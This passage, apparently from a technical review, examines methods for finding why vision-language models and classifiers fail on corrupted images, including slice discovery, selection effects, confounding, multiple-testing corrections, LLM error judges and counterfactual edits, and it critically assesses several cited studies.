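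This is the only method described here that was tested on complete VLMs that generate answers, but the images were not perturbed. To adapt it to damaged images, researchers could give the VLM under study the damaged photograph and the verifier the clean one, so that the damage would not affect its verdict. The questioner should be rewarded only if the VLM answered the same question correctly with the clean photograph. Otherwise, the questioner would mostly find questions that the VLM gets wrong even with the clean photograph.

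## Why do these algorithms often name the wrong cause?

A group of errors helps an engineer only if it lets them work out where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this. They trained ResNet-18, a small neural network, to recognise objects in COCO's everyday photographs. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and kept each algorithm's four top-ranked slices for each object. For comparison, they added 20 slices of randomly chosen model errors, making 60 in total.

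Fifteen computer science students described 12 slices each, with three students assigned to each slice. Each slice appeared as 20 photographs, with the model's errors outlined in red. The student had to name one kind of picture on which the model underperforms, such as "broccoli on pizza", and mark the photographs that fitted that description.

The researchers then checked each hypothesis on a new sample. CLIP ranked all the photographs of the object by their similarity to the student's description, and the researchers kept up to 40 that matched it. They dropped 44 of the 180 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 points lower on these photographs than on the 100 that CLIP rated closest to the object's name alone. The last two columns of the table show the results when the researchers changed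 the method of checking.

| Source of the slice | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, with a different CLIP search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | – | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main analysis, only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors of 7 to 8 points are probably too small, because they were calculated as if the hypotheses were independent, even though three students described each slice.

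The method of checking matters because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views. The model recognised 88 per cent of the broccoli photographs that CLIP chose, but only 58 per cent of all broccoli photographs. If it recognised half of the broccoli on pizza, the gap would be 38 points by the main method, which compares with CLIP's choices, and 8 points if compared with all the photographs, so the same hypothesis would be correct by one method and wrong by the other. A different search, for photographs that fitted the description better than the object's plain name, found more matches but also harder ones. Domino came first and random errors last under every method, but the percentages are not reliable.

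A description that fitted the slice well was no more likely to be correct. The number of photographs a description fitted had a correlation of only 0.08 with the performance gap. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all hypotheses based on Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices.

People also drew different conclusions from the same pictures. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for 25 per cent of the two algorithms' 40 slices, and all three gave different descriptions for 30 per cent. The count favoured agreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. Some slices probably contained more than one pattern. In a pilot study that allowed free descriptions, people often joined two groups with "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal.

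Even a correct hypothesis in this study describes only where the model fails, not why. Broccoli on pizza might be hard to recognise because the pieces are small, cheese covers them, or the training photographs showed broccoli on plates. So probably fewer students could have named the cause than had a correct hypothesis.

This is an older study of a small classifier, and nobody seems to have published a similar one on VLMs. Jain and colleagues searched for failures in VLMs in 2026. They measured how often their questions succeeded and how varied the questions were, but did not test whether people could infer a correct cause from them.

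### Choosing errors makes a harmless property look harmful

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people because they are built to return errors. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of 1,000 stop signs, and 200 of the signs are in snow. Snow doesn't affect how often the model misses a sign, but an algorithm returns 20 snowy photographs, and the model missed the sign in 18 of them.

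| Photographs | Missed | Recognised | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without snow | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| With snow | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| The slice | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Every photograph in the slice shows snow, so "stop signs in snow" describes it perfectly. But the algorithm picked 18 of the 60 missed signs in snow, or 30 per cent, and only 2 of the 140 recognised ones, or 1.4 per cent. Let $F$ mean that a photograph shows snow, $e$ that the model missed the sign, and $R$ that the algorithm returned the photograph. By Bayes' rule,

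$$P(e\mid F,R)=\frac{P(e\mid F)\,P(R\mid e,F)}{P(e\mid F)\,P(R\mid e,F)+P(\neg e\mid F)\,P(R\mid \neg e,F)}$$

which here gives $(0.3\times0.3)/(0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.0143)=0.9$. The engineer needs $P(e\mid F)$, which is still 0.3.

An ordinary significance test on the slice would not reveal the problem, because the test assumes a random sample and the algorithm did not choose the photographs at random. In a random sample of 20 snowy photographs, the chance of at least 18 misses would be less than one in 20 million, so the test would report an extremely strong effect of snow.

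The user study measured how often people's hypotheses were wrong, but not how often the selection effect was the reason. The selection effect is a likely explanation because it would also explain why hypotheses that fit well were no more likely to be correct.

Testing the model on new photographs solves this particular problem if the tester chooses them by the description alone. Among 40 new photographs of stop signs in snow, the model would miss about 12, or 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That result would rule out an error rate of 90 per cent, but not a small effect of snow. Choosing the new photographs by the algorithm's own rule could bring the problem back. PlaneSpot, for example, groups images partly by the model's confidence, so its rule would tend to select errors again.

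Other researchers have tried to complete the slice. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, which starts from a hypothesis and tries to find every example that fits it, whether or not the model was right. *VISLIX* (2025) groups an object detector's errors by their embeddings. Before calculating error rates, it adds each correct detection whose distance to the nearest error is smaller than the average distance between neighbouring errors in the slice. This would add many of the recognised signs in snow if they lay among the missed ones, but leave out any that lay further away.

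An algorithm can also form the groups without using the errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) groups all the test images by their embeddings, whether the model got them right or wrong. It first subtracts the average embedding of each class, so that the groups depend more on the surroundings than on the main object. A VLM then describes a collage of images from each group in five words. The error rate of such a group is free of the selection effect, but the five words may still describe something unrelated to the errors.

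### New photographs can confirm the wrong property

A description can pass the check on new data and still name the wrong cause. Suppose now that the model misses half of all small signs and a tenth of all large ones, whatever the weather. The snowy photographs come mostly from country roads, where signs are further away and look smaller.

| | Small signs missed | Large signs missed | All signs missed |
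|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80 of 160 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| No snow | 120 of 240 (50%) | 56 of 560 (10%) | 176 of 800 (22%) |

The model does make more errors in snow, and new photographs from the same roads would show the same difference. But clearing the snow would not help, and training on more snowy photographs might help only because they would include more small signs.

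Looking for counterexamples can separate the two properties. Large signs in snow and small signs in clear weather are useful because the two hypotheses predict different results for them. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools show people such evidence, since most tools retrieve photographs similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. Several of their participants also asked to see more photographs than the 20 in the slice. Looking for counterexamples only works if the dataset contains them. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, argues that fixed datasets make it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure because they cover some combinations of factors much better than others.

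Researchers have measured this problem in image classifiers. In the bird data that Konforti and colleagues used, a water background alone did not explain the errors on land birds, and CB-SLICE also pointed to wrong predictions of the birds' size. Nearly all the medium-sized birds with a lake behind them were water birds, so the data contain hardly any examples that could show how much background and size each contributed to the errors.

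Sometimes a combination of properties causes the errors, rather than any single one. Konforti and colleagues also trained a model to add two handwritten digits. In 90 per cent of the training images that showed two ones, they coloured the digits red. CB-SLICE then found a group of errors on pairs of ones that were not red. The model had recognised both digits correctly but got the sum wrong because it had rarely seen two ones in another colour. The description "a one on the left" would fit every image in the group, but it would name the wrong cause, because a one did not cause these errors in other pairs.

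Descriptions from a separate model can be less accurate. When Konforti and colleagues applied Domino's naming method to a group of women whom a face classifier had misclassified, it suggested "man" as the explanation. Another method, Bias-to-Text, suggested "native". The group came from CB-SLICE, so this was not a test of Domino's full procedure, but it shows that the words nearest to a group of images may not even describe what the images have in common.

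Nobody has measured how often correlated properties mislead a search for the causes of VLM failures on damaged images. It probably happens there too, because fog, darkness and motion blur tend to occur in particular places and at particular times of day. Some questions may also be more common in some conditions. If users mostly ask about small print when they photograph documents in poor indoor lighting, the lighting may look like the cause of errors that are due to the size of the text.

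### Some hypotheses pass by chance

The more descriptions an algorithm tries, the more will look harmful by chance. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of all signs and no property of the photographs affects its error rate. About 5 per cent of random groups of 20 photographs will still have an error rate of 50 per cent or more. With 40 photographs per group, the share falls to 0.6 per cent.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly when a method such as HiBug2 searches for combinations of tags. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, HiBug2 produced 183 slices with one tag, 713 with two and 2,770 with three. If every slice with three tags had 20 photographs and no tag mattered, about 130 of those slices would still show a gap of 20 points or more by chance.

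Only 36 per cent of HiBug2's 3,666 slices matched one that experts had defined, compared with 74 per cent of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses. That leaves about 2,350 slices and 27 hypotheses without a match. Chance is probably only part of the reason, since many of the tag combinations were too general to describe a specific failure, but the comparison does not show how large a part it played.

A standard safeguard is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a tester accepts. The tester calculates a $p$-value for each of $m$ hypotheses, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the property made no difference, and sorts them from smallest to largest. With $q$ as the tolerated share of false findings, the tester finds the largest $i$ for which

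$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i\,q}{m}$$

and accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. With 3,666 hypotheses and a limit of 5 per cent, a single hypothesis could pass on its own only if its $p$-value were below 0.000014. This is the correction that left GH-ESD's results stable. But the procedure assumes that each $p$-value is valid. The misleading slice of snowy stop signs would pass easily, with a $p$-value below 0.00000005.

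An algorithm that revises its hypotheses is harder to correct, because the final list does not show how many versions it tried. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a search for weaknesses in a small VLM that began with a list of suspected ones, drawn partly from an analysis of the model's errors. Over successive rounds, the search rewrote every item on the list and added types of failure that the list had not covered. The original hypotheses apparently needed revision, but rewriting them does not show that the new versions are right.

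The same search also takes more images from sources on which the model has been failing. With $|S|$ sources, and $\hat r_s$ as the failure rate so far on source $s$, it chooses that source with probability

$$p_s\propto\frac{\epsilon}{|S|}+(1-\epsilon)\,\hat r_s,\qquad \epsilon=0.35$$

If two sources had failure rates of 10 and 40 per cent, the search would take about 64 per cent of its images from the worse one. The overall failure rate would then be 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the search sampled both equally. This is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but a tester needs a separate random sample to estimate how common they are.

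### Benchmarks reward finding what researchers already know

To score a slice discovery algorithm, researchers need to know which groups of inputs the model does poorly on. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that most public datasets don't label coherent groups of this kind, so researchers create weaknesses on purpose or use ones that earlier work has documented. An algorithm gets no credit for finding a real weakness outside this known set, and its score may not drop when it reports a false one.

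Precision at 10, the most common score, shows why. Let $S^*_1,\dots,S^*_n$ be the known slices, and $P_{10}(S^*_i,S_j)$ the share of the ten most typical images in reported group $S_j$ that belong to known slice $S^*_i$. In the version that Konforti and colleagues use, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j P_{10}(S^*_i,S_j)$$

Because the score uses a maximum, only the best match for each known slice counts. An algorithm could add a thousand meaningless groups without lowering it. HiBug2 had a precision at 10 of 0.63 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, even though nearly two thirds of its slices were unrelated to any slice on the experts' list.

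Plumb and colleagues use a score that does count false reports. Their false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that do not belong to any true weakness. With $\hat\Psi_k$ as one of $K$ reported groups, $\Psi_m$ as a true weakness and $\lambda$ as the required overlap,

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_m\frac{|\hat\Psi_k\cap\Psi_m|}{|\hat\Psi_k|}<\lambda\right]$$

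Calculating it requires a complete list of the model's weaknesses, which nobody has for a model trained on ordinary photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore calculated it on SpotCheck, their set of drawings with planted weaknesses.

PlaneSpot does well on such drawings. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) repeated part of the benchmark, and its results suggest that PlaneSpot found about 85 per cent of the weaknesses and that only about 7 per cent of its reports were false. In the user study, 51 per cent of the hypotheses that students formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. These two error rates measure different things, since the students had to put each slice into words. But SpotCheck also removes the selection effect almost entirely, because its models get about 99 per cent of the images outside the planted weaknesses right and almost none of those inside.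 When a model fails on every image of a certain kind, a group of errors represents that kind accurately, but models rarely fail so completely on natural weaknesses.

GH-ESD's benchmark has more realistic photographs, but it excludes errors outside the listed slices, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Konforti and colleagues examined groups outside their list of known weaknesses, but could judge those groups only by looking at examples.

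### Damage can mislead the search as well

The algorithms use CLIP or a VLM to group, describe or retrieve photographs, and damage to the photographs can affect these tools too. Damage makes CLIP's embeddings more alike and may also leave its own traces in them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites work by Ramos and colleagues, who found that vision encoders record how a camera captured a picture and how software processed it, and that these traces can outweigh what the picture shows. An algorithm might therefore group all the foggy photographs together and name fog as the cause, even if the errors came from something else the photographs shared.

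A VLM that describes the group might make the opposite mistake and leave out the damage. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that VLMs had a limited ability to identify a corruption unless the prompt mentioned it. They tended to give general driving advice instead, such as keeping a safe distance. Asking about fog or blur helped some models, but a tester has to suspect the damage before asking about it.

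The check on new photographs could fail for similar reasons. If CLIP ranks clear views of foggy signs higher, as it did for broccoli, it will return the photographs with the thinnest fog, and the hypothesis "signs in fog" will look weaker than it is. Testers who add the damage themselves can avoid some of these problems by grouping the clean originals and using only the errors from the damaged copies. They can't do this with photographs that were already damaged when users sent them in.

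These are inferences from how the tools behave on damaged images. There seems to be no published test in which researchers corrupted images, collected the resulting VLM errors, and checked whether slice discovery found the right explanation. Such a test would not be hard to set up, because the researchers would know which images they had damaged and how.

Having people label thousands of the photographs that CLIP misjudges is expensive. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the work by having an algorithm choose which examples to label. A person labels a few examples as inside or outside a slice, a small classifier is trained on those labels, and the algorithm then chooses the examples the classifier is least certain about for the person to label next.

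They tested this on online comments, using the internal vectors of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The slices were categories that people had already defined and labelled, such as comments about Christians or comments that readers had marked with "disagree". For the "disagree" slice, the best classifier reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Choosing examples the classifier was uncertain about worked better than choosing at random. Simpler classifiers could also recognise slices about identity with a few hundred labels, but hardly improved on some slices based on readers' reactions with fewer than 1,000.

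The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice was. If 80 per cent of the comments lay outside it, a classifier that always predicted "outside" would score 80 per cent. The method also measures only whether an example belongs to a slice. For the road signs, a person could label a sample of photographs for fog and sign size, including signs that the model read correctly. This would give more reliable error rates for each combination of fog and sign size than CLIP's labels do, but it would not be enough to show that fog causes the errors.

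### A judge's label describes the answer

Some researchers have a language model sort each error into a named category instead of searching for groups. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Mehmet Kaan Erol had GPT-4o sort 400 errors made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M, all on undamaged pictures. In "object blindness", the model fails to identify a prominent object. In "semantic drift", it identifies the object but gets something about it wrong, such as its colour. In "prior bias", it gives an answer that would suit a typical scene of that kind, whatever the picture shows. The other two categories were spatial errors, including miscounting, and everything else.

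Erol intends each label to name the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. GPT-4o could not test this causal claim because it received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer as text, without the picture.

In one published example, the question is how many wheels are visible. The correct answer is six, but both models answered two, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B added that they were on the motorcycle in the foreground. A rule-based program labelled this a spatial error because the question asks for a number. That label doesn't show which of several possible causes led to the error. The vision encoder may have lost the other wheels, or the language model may have counted only the nearest motorcycle or relied on the fact that motorcycles usually have two wheels.

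The label also depends on the method used to assign it. For captions of COCO photographs, the rule-based program put every error under object blindness, because the captions shared no words with the correct ones. Excluding spatial and miscellaneous errors, GPT-4o put 83 per cent of Qwen's errors and 53 per cent of SmolVLM2's under semantic drift. Erol did not have GPT-4o label the same errors twice, so the consistency of its labels is unknown.

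On questions about photographs, GPT-4o attributed 20.4 per cent of Qwen's errors and 4.2 per cent of SmolVLM2's to prior bias, again leaving out the other two categories. Erol suggests that the larger model's stronger language component produces more answers based on what scenes usually contain, but says the study does not establish any of its explanations for the differences between the models. These percentages represent only 11 and 3 answers, and the text of an answer cannot show whether the model used the picture. Asking the same questions without the pictures would be a better test, because an answer that came from the language prior should usually stay the same.

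*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a longer list of 12 categories, including counting, spatial relations and reading text, with GPT-5 as the judge. It reports that different models' errors often fall into the same categories, and that another model can learn to predict the category from the picture and the question alone. The paper uses these predictions to choose hints that steer a model away from a likely error. But a category that can be predicted before the model answers may largely reflect the type of question. If a VLM gives the wrong number of birds in a foggy photograph, "counting" is a reasonable label whether the fog hid some birds or the model saw them all and miscounted.

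## Can the cause be found by changing one thing at a time?

Suppose a VLM gives the wrong number of birds in a foggy photograph. The most direct way to find out whether fog caused the mistake is to show the model the same birds without the fog and ask again. This is called a counterfactual test. Let $Y(x)$ be 1 if the model answers correctly about picture $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $x_{-k}$ be the same picture without factor $k$. The effect of removing the factor from this picture is

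$$Y(x_{-k})-Y(x)$$

and the average over many pictures is the accuracy that removing it recovers.

This test is better than slice discovery at separating the effects of properties that occur together. In the road sign example, most of the snowy signs were also small. Adding snow to clear photographs would not change how many signs the model missed, but shrinking the large signs would raise the share of them it missed from a tenth to half. The tester also counts the result for every photograph, which avoids the selection effect that comes from studying a group chosen for its errors.

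### Background, size and viewpoint

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, built a test of this kind, called COVAR, for 18 versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image editor place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a snowy landscape and a living room. They then applied seven kinds of change to each of these 33,000 pictures, making 11 more from each (four for scale, two for viewpoint and one for each of the other five kinds), for a total of 396,000. The models had to pick the right class from ImageNet's 1,000.

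For one CLIP model, the new backgrounds alone lowered accuracy by an average of 24 points from its level on the original photographs. The loss was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels, which are river birds. The table shows the results when the researchers changed one more thing, averaged over the 18 models using the published results for each.

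| Version of the picture | What changes | Accuracy (%) | Errors driven by background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | The starting point for the rest | 59.0 | 18.5 |
| Crop | Keeps the central 60 to 90 per cent | 59.9 | 15.7 |
| Horizontal flip | Mirrors left and right | 58.5 | 16.2 |
| Translation | Shifts the picture by up to 20 per cent | 58.4 | 16.0 |
| Rotation | Turns it by up to 45 degrees | 51.3 | 17.6 |
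| Vertical flip | Mirrors top and bottom | 43.2 | 17.5 |
| Scale | Makes the object smaller in the frame | 31.1 | 35.1 |
| Viewpoint | Shows the object from another side | 29.7 | 19.6 |

Changes in viewpoint and scale lowered accuracy the most, by 29 and 28 points. Viewpoint lowered it more than scale for 12 of the 18 models, although Agarwal and colleagues call scale the most challenging change.

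The last column comes from a second kind of intervention, on the visual tokens inside CLIP. Agarwal and colleagues sort an image's patches into groups with similar embeddings. They then stop CLIP's summary vector from attending to one group at a time, and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. If $s$ is the original score and $s_j$ the score without group $j$, the weight of group $k$ is

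$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

An error counts as background-driven if the heavily weighted patches overlap more with the background than with the objects in the foreground.

This measure shows why the cause of a loss in accuracy cannot be inferred from the loss alone. CounterAnimals, an earlier test, splits animal photographs into an easy and a hard set and treats the difference in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on the background. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy set and 46.6 per cent of the hard set, but only 6 to 7 per cent of its errors in either set were driven by the background. On these figures, the background explains little more than one percentage point of the 14.5-point difference. The model far more often confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

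On COVAR, shrinking the object almost doubled the share of background-driven errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the models rely more on the background when the object is small, but part of the increase may come from the measure itself. They enlarged the canvas by a factor of up to eight. If that factor applies to the width, an object that once filled a 224-pixel picture would be 28 pixels across, less than two patches wide in a common CLIP model. Any region of moderate size that mattered to the model would then lie mostly in the background.

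A smaller object also has fewer pixels, so the scale test changes both size and detail. Three pairs of models in the study differ mainly in input resolution. Higher resolution changed accuracy on the small objects by +3.5, +1.1 and −1.4 points, which suggests that detail was not the main problem. But if the shrunken objects had already lost detail in the saved pictures, a higher input resolution could not have restored it.

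### When two kinds of damage act together

Changing one factor gives a clear result only if that factor's effect does not depend on the other factors. Suppose a VLM has the following accuracy (%) on photographs of road signs.

| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 90 | 85 |
| Low light | 84 | 55 |

Blur and low light together lower the model's score by 35 points. If the tester starts with clean photographs, adding only blur lowers the score by 5 points and adding only low light lowers it by 6, which accounts for just 11 of the 35. If the tester starts with photographs that are both blurred and dark, removing only the blur recovers 29 points and removing only the low light recovers 30. These add up to 59 points, far more than the model lost. Both experiments change one thing at a time, and all of these numbers are correct.

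The difference comes from an interaction of $35-5-6=24$ points, which appears only when both kinds of damage are present. If damage never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then between 24 and 29 of every 100 photographs fail only when they are both blurred and dark. Removing either kind of damage from such a photograph restores the right answer, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the error.

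Shapley values offer a way to divide the loss anyway. They come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a group among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ kinds of damage and $v(S)$ the accuracy lost when only the kinds in the set $S$ are present. The share of damage $k$ is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average loss from adding damage $k$, taken over every order in which the kinds of damage could arrive. Two kinds can arrive in only two orders. Blur costs 5 points if it comes first and 29 if it comes after low light, and low light costs 6 or 30:

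$$\phi_{\text{blur}}=\frac{5+29}{2}=17\qquad \phi_{\text{low light}}=\frac{6+30}{2}=18$$

The shares now add up to 35, but only because the formula assigns half of the 24-point interaction to each kind of damage. This split is a convention and doesn't explain why the model fails. The model might be able to read a sign from either its sharp edges or its contrast, and fail only after losing both. Alternatively, blur and darkness might weaken the same signal until it falls below some threshold. Either mechanism could produce the four accuracies in the table, and therefore the same shares of 17 and 18. Darkening the sharp photographs further would help to distinguish the two mechanisms, since under the second, extreme darkness alone should be enough to make the model fail.

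The shares are also a poor guide to repairs, because no repair in this example gains 17 points. Sharpening the pictures without brightening them would gain 29 points, but only 5 if the lighting had already been fixed.

Testing every combination of $n$ kinds of damage takes $2^n$ versions of each picture, which is 64 for six kinds and more than 500,000 for the 19 corruptions in BENCH-C.

### Estimating what a repair would do for a robot

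Repeated tests are especially expensive for robots, because each one requires a complete attempt at a task. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, try to estimate the benefit of a repair from one camera image and the robot's instruction. Let $c$ be the set of corruptions present, $s$ the clean scene together with the instruction, and $r(c;s)$ the probability that the robot fails. The benefit of removing corruption $k$ is

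$$\Delta_k(c;s)=r(c;s)-r(c\setminus k;\,s)$$

They train a separate model to predict this difference, in four steps:

1. A SigLIP encoder, which training leaves unchanged, turns the image and the instruction into a vector of features.
2. One small network converts the features into a description of the scene. Another converts them into a description of the corruptions, with a block of four numbers for each known type.
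3. A final network predicts the risk of failure from both descriptions.
4. To estimate the benefit of removing fog, the researchers set the fog block to zero, leave everything else alone and predict the risk again. The estimate is the fall in predicted risk, or zero if the risk rises.

Step 4 works only if a block of zeros stands for the absence of fog, so training pushes each block towards zero in episodes without that corruption. Training is also meant to remove information about corruption from the scene description, because the final network could otherwise detect the fog there. A further training term pushes the mean predicted risk after the fog block is set to zero towards the mean for episodes with the same other corruptions but no fog.

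The method needs many labelled episodes but no clean copy of the scene. Sobolewski and colleagues ran 2,500 attempts in the LIBERO simulator for each of two policies, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. These covered clean images, six corruptions from LIBERO-Plus, and 17 combinations of those corruptions.

They compared the estimates with differences in observed failure rates on attempts kept out of training. With several corruptions present, the average error was 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.06 for $\pi_{0.5}$, on a scale where 1 is the difference between certain failure and certain success. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of three commercial VLMs on this measure, had errors of 0.24 and 0.25. However, the researchers had asked the VLMs to rate each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10 and then divided by ten, so a rating of 7 was treated as a predicted 0.7 fall in risk, which the VLMs hadn't been asked to predict.

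A fairer comparison uses only each method's choice of which corruption to remove first. For OpenVLA, the new method's choices reduced risk by an average of 0.011 less than the best choice, and the best VLM's choices reduced it by 0.098 less. The VLMs usually detected the corruptions correctly, so their difficulty was in judging which ones mattered to a particular policy.

In the OpenVLA simulations, changes to lighting and camera position interacted in the opposite way to blur and low light. With both changes present, the method predicted that correcting only the lighting would lower the risk by 0.04 and correcting only the camera would lower it by 0.19. Correcting both would lower it by 0.86, close to the observed 0.85. Either change was usually enough to make the robot fail, so someone who tried one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither change mattered much. The Shapley shares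 would be 0.355 for lighting and 0.505 for the camera, although each repair alone would lower the risk by much less than its share.

The last test used a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. The table compares the observed drop in failure rate, the method's estimate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rating.

| Corruption | Observed | Estimated | VLM rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
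| Fog (simulated) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur (simulated) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Distracting object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The close match is less impressive than it looks. Each condition had only 25 attempts, so 0.04 corresponds to a single failure. The observed figures also include the attempts used for training, so the table mostly shows that the model learned the averages in its training data.

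The same problem affects the simulations to some extent, because their targets are averages for each combination of corruptions. A simple alternative would be to detect the corruptions, which the model does with 99 per cent accuracy, and look up their failure rates in the training data. The published comparisons do not include this. Some evidence suggests that the model does more than this lookup could. It was better than the true average rates at predicting which corrupted attempts would fail, and its estimate for fog changed with the fog's density. But neither result shows that its estimate of a repair's benefit is right for an individual scene. Checking that would require rerunning the same scene with and without the corruption, which a simulator allows.

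The method also has no block for a corruption missing from its training data. It can often flag an unfamiliar image, but it can't estimate the effect of removing the new corruption. Even for familiar corruptions, the separation is incomplete, because a probe could still partly detect corruption from the scene description. Setting a block to zero therefore changes a prediction about the robot, and testing that prediction requires an actual repair.

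### Changing the feature that a model gives as its reason

A VLM's own explanation can suggest which factor a tester should change. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) calls this method explanation-driven counterfactual testing. In one example, a VLM said that a picture showed rugby because the ball was oval. After an image editor replaced the ball with a round football, the VLM still answered rugby and still described an oval ball.

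In this procedure, the VLM first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model picks up to two visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor alters them one after the other. After each edit, the VLM answers and explains again. A language model then judges whether the new answer fits the edited image and whether the new explanation relies only on things still in the image. The VLM passes if both are true.

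A model can pass Ding and colleagues' test without changing its answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car after the editor removes the headlights, but stop citing them.

They tested six VLMs on 300 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and spatial arrangements. The table gives the results as percentages. The first two columns of results are for one edit, and the last is the average pass rate over all edits.

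| Model | Answer fits, one edit | Explanation fits, one edit | Both fit, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 46 | 44 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58 | 50 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65 | 51 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 55 | 51 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 60 |

Even the best model failed about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers chose pictures sensitive to such edits, so this rate does not estimate how often explanations are wrong in ordinary use. The ranking is also uncertain, because Gemini's score ranged from 53 to 61 per cent depending on which language model extracted the features and judged the answers, and which editor altered the pictures.

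A failure is informative because a model that cites an oval ball when the ball is round is not describing the picture. A pass is less informative. Ding and colleagues point out that it shows only that this edit exposed no inconsistency, and does not prove that the explanation describes the model's internal process. The edits also tend to replace one clue with another. If the VLM had switched its answer to football, the round ball might have caused the switch even if the oval ball had played little part in the first answer. Removing the ball altogether would test the original reason more directly.

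In a smaller experiment in the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B counted a vehicle's axles in 48 traffic pictures. Its accuracy was 69.0 per cent on the originals and 34.5 per cent on edited versions. Those percentages can't come from 48 pictures, but they fit 20 and 10 correct answers out of 29. The drop suggests that the model often didn't count the axles it was shown, unless the editor drew them badly.

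### Did the edit change only one thing?

All these tests depend on the edit leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Ding and colleagues check this automatically by outlining the target object with a small margin and comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel. An edit is valid if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30 per cent of those outside it did. An edit could therefore alter more than a quarter of the background and still pass. Two people reviewed 128 edits and agreed with the automatic check on 90 and 95 per cent of them, so gross errors were probably uncommon. But people may overlook small changes in texture that affect a VLM.

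COVAR is more exposed to this problem. To create a new viewpoint, a generative model had to invent sides of the object that the photograph did not show. If it drew the back of a locomotive badly and CLIP misclassified the image as a result, the error would be counted as sensitivity to viewpoint. The same doubt applies to the 24-point drop in accuracy with new backgrounds. One control would be to have the editor replace the lake in a swan photograph with another lake. If accuracy still fell, at least part of the drop would come from the editing.

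Simple image filters avoid inventing things, but their results often look artificial. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared two filter libraries with four generative editors for adding fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars in clear daylight. Three VLMs then judged whether each result looked real and still showed the same scene.

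The VLMs accepted 95 per cent of the pictures from the best generative editor, Qwen, and 26 per cent of those from the better filter library. The filters came closest with fog, where about 62 to 64 per cent of their pictures passed, but at most 16 per cent of their night pictures did. Nearly all rejections of the better filter library were for looking unrealistic, whereas 67 per cent of the rejections for Qwen and 74 per cent of those for OpenAI's editor were only for altering the scene. Such rejections made up about one in ten of all judgements on OpenAI's editor.

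In a counterfactual test, an edit that alters other parts of the scene is often worse than one that looks artificial. Artificial-looking fog doesn't change how many cars are in the image, but if the editor also removes a distant car while adding the fog, a question about the number of cars has a new correct answer.

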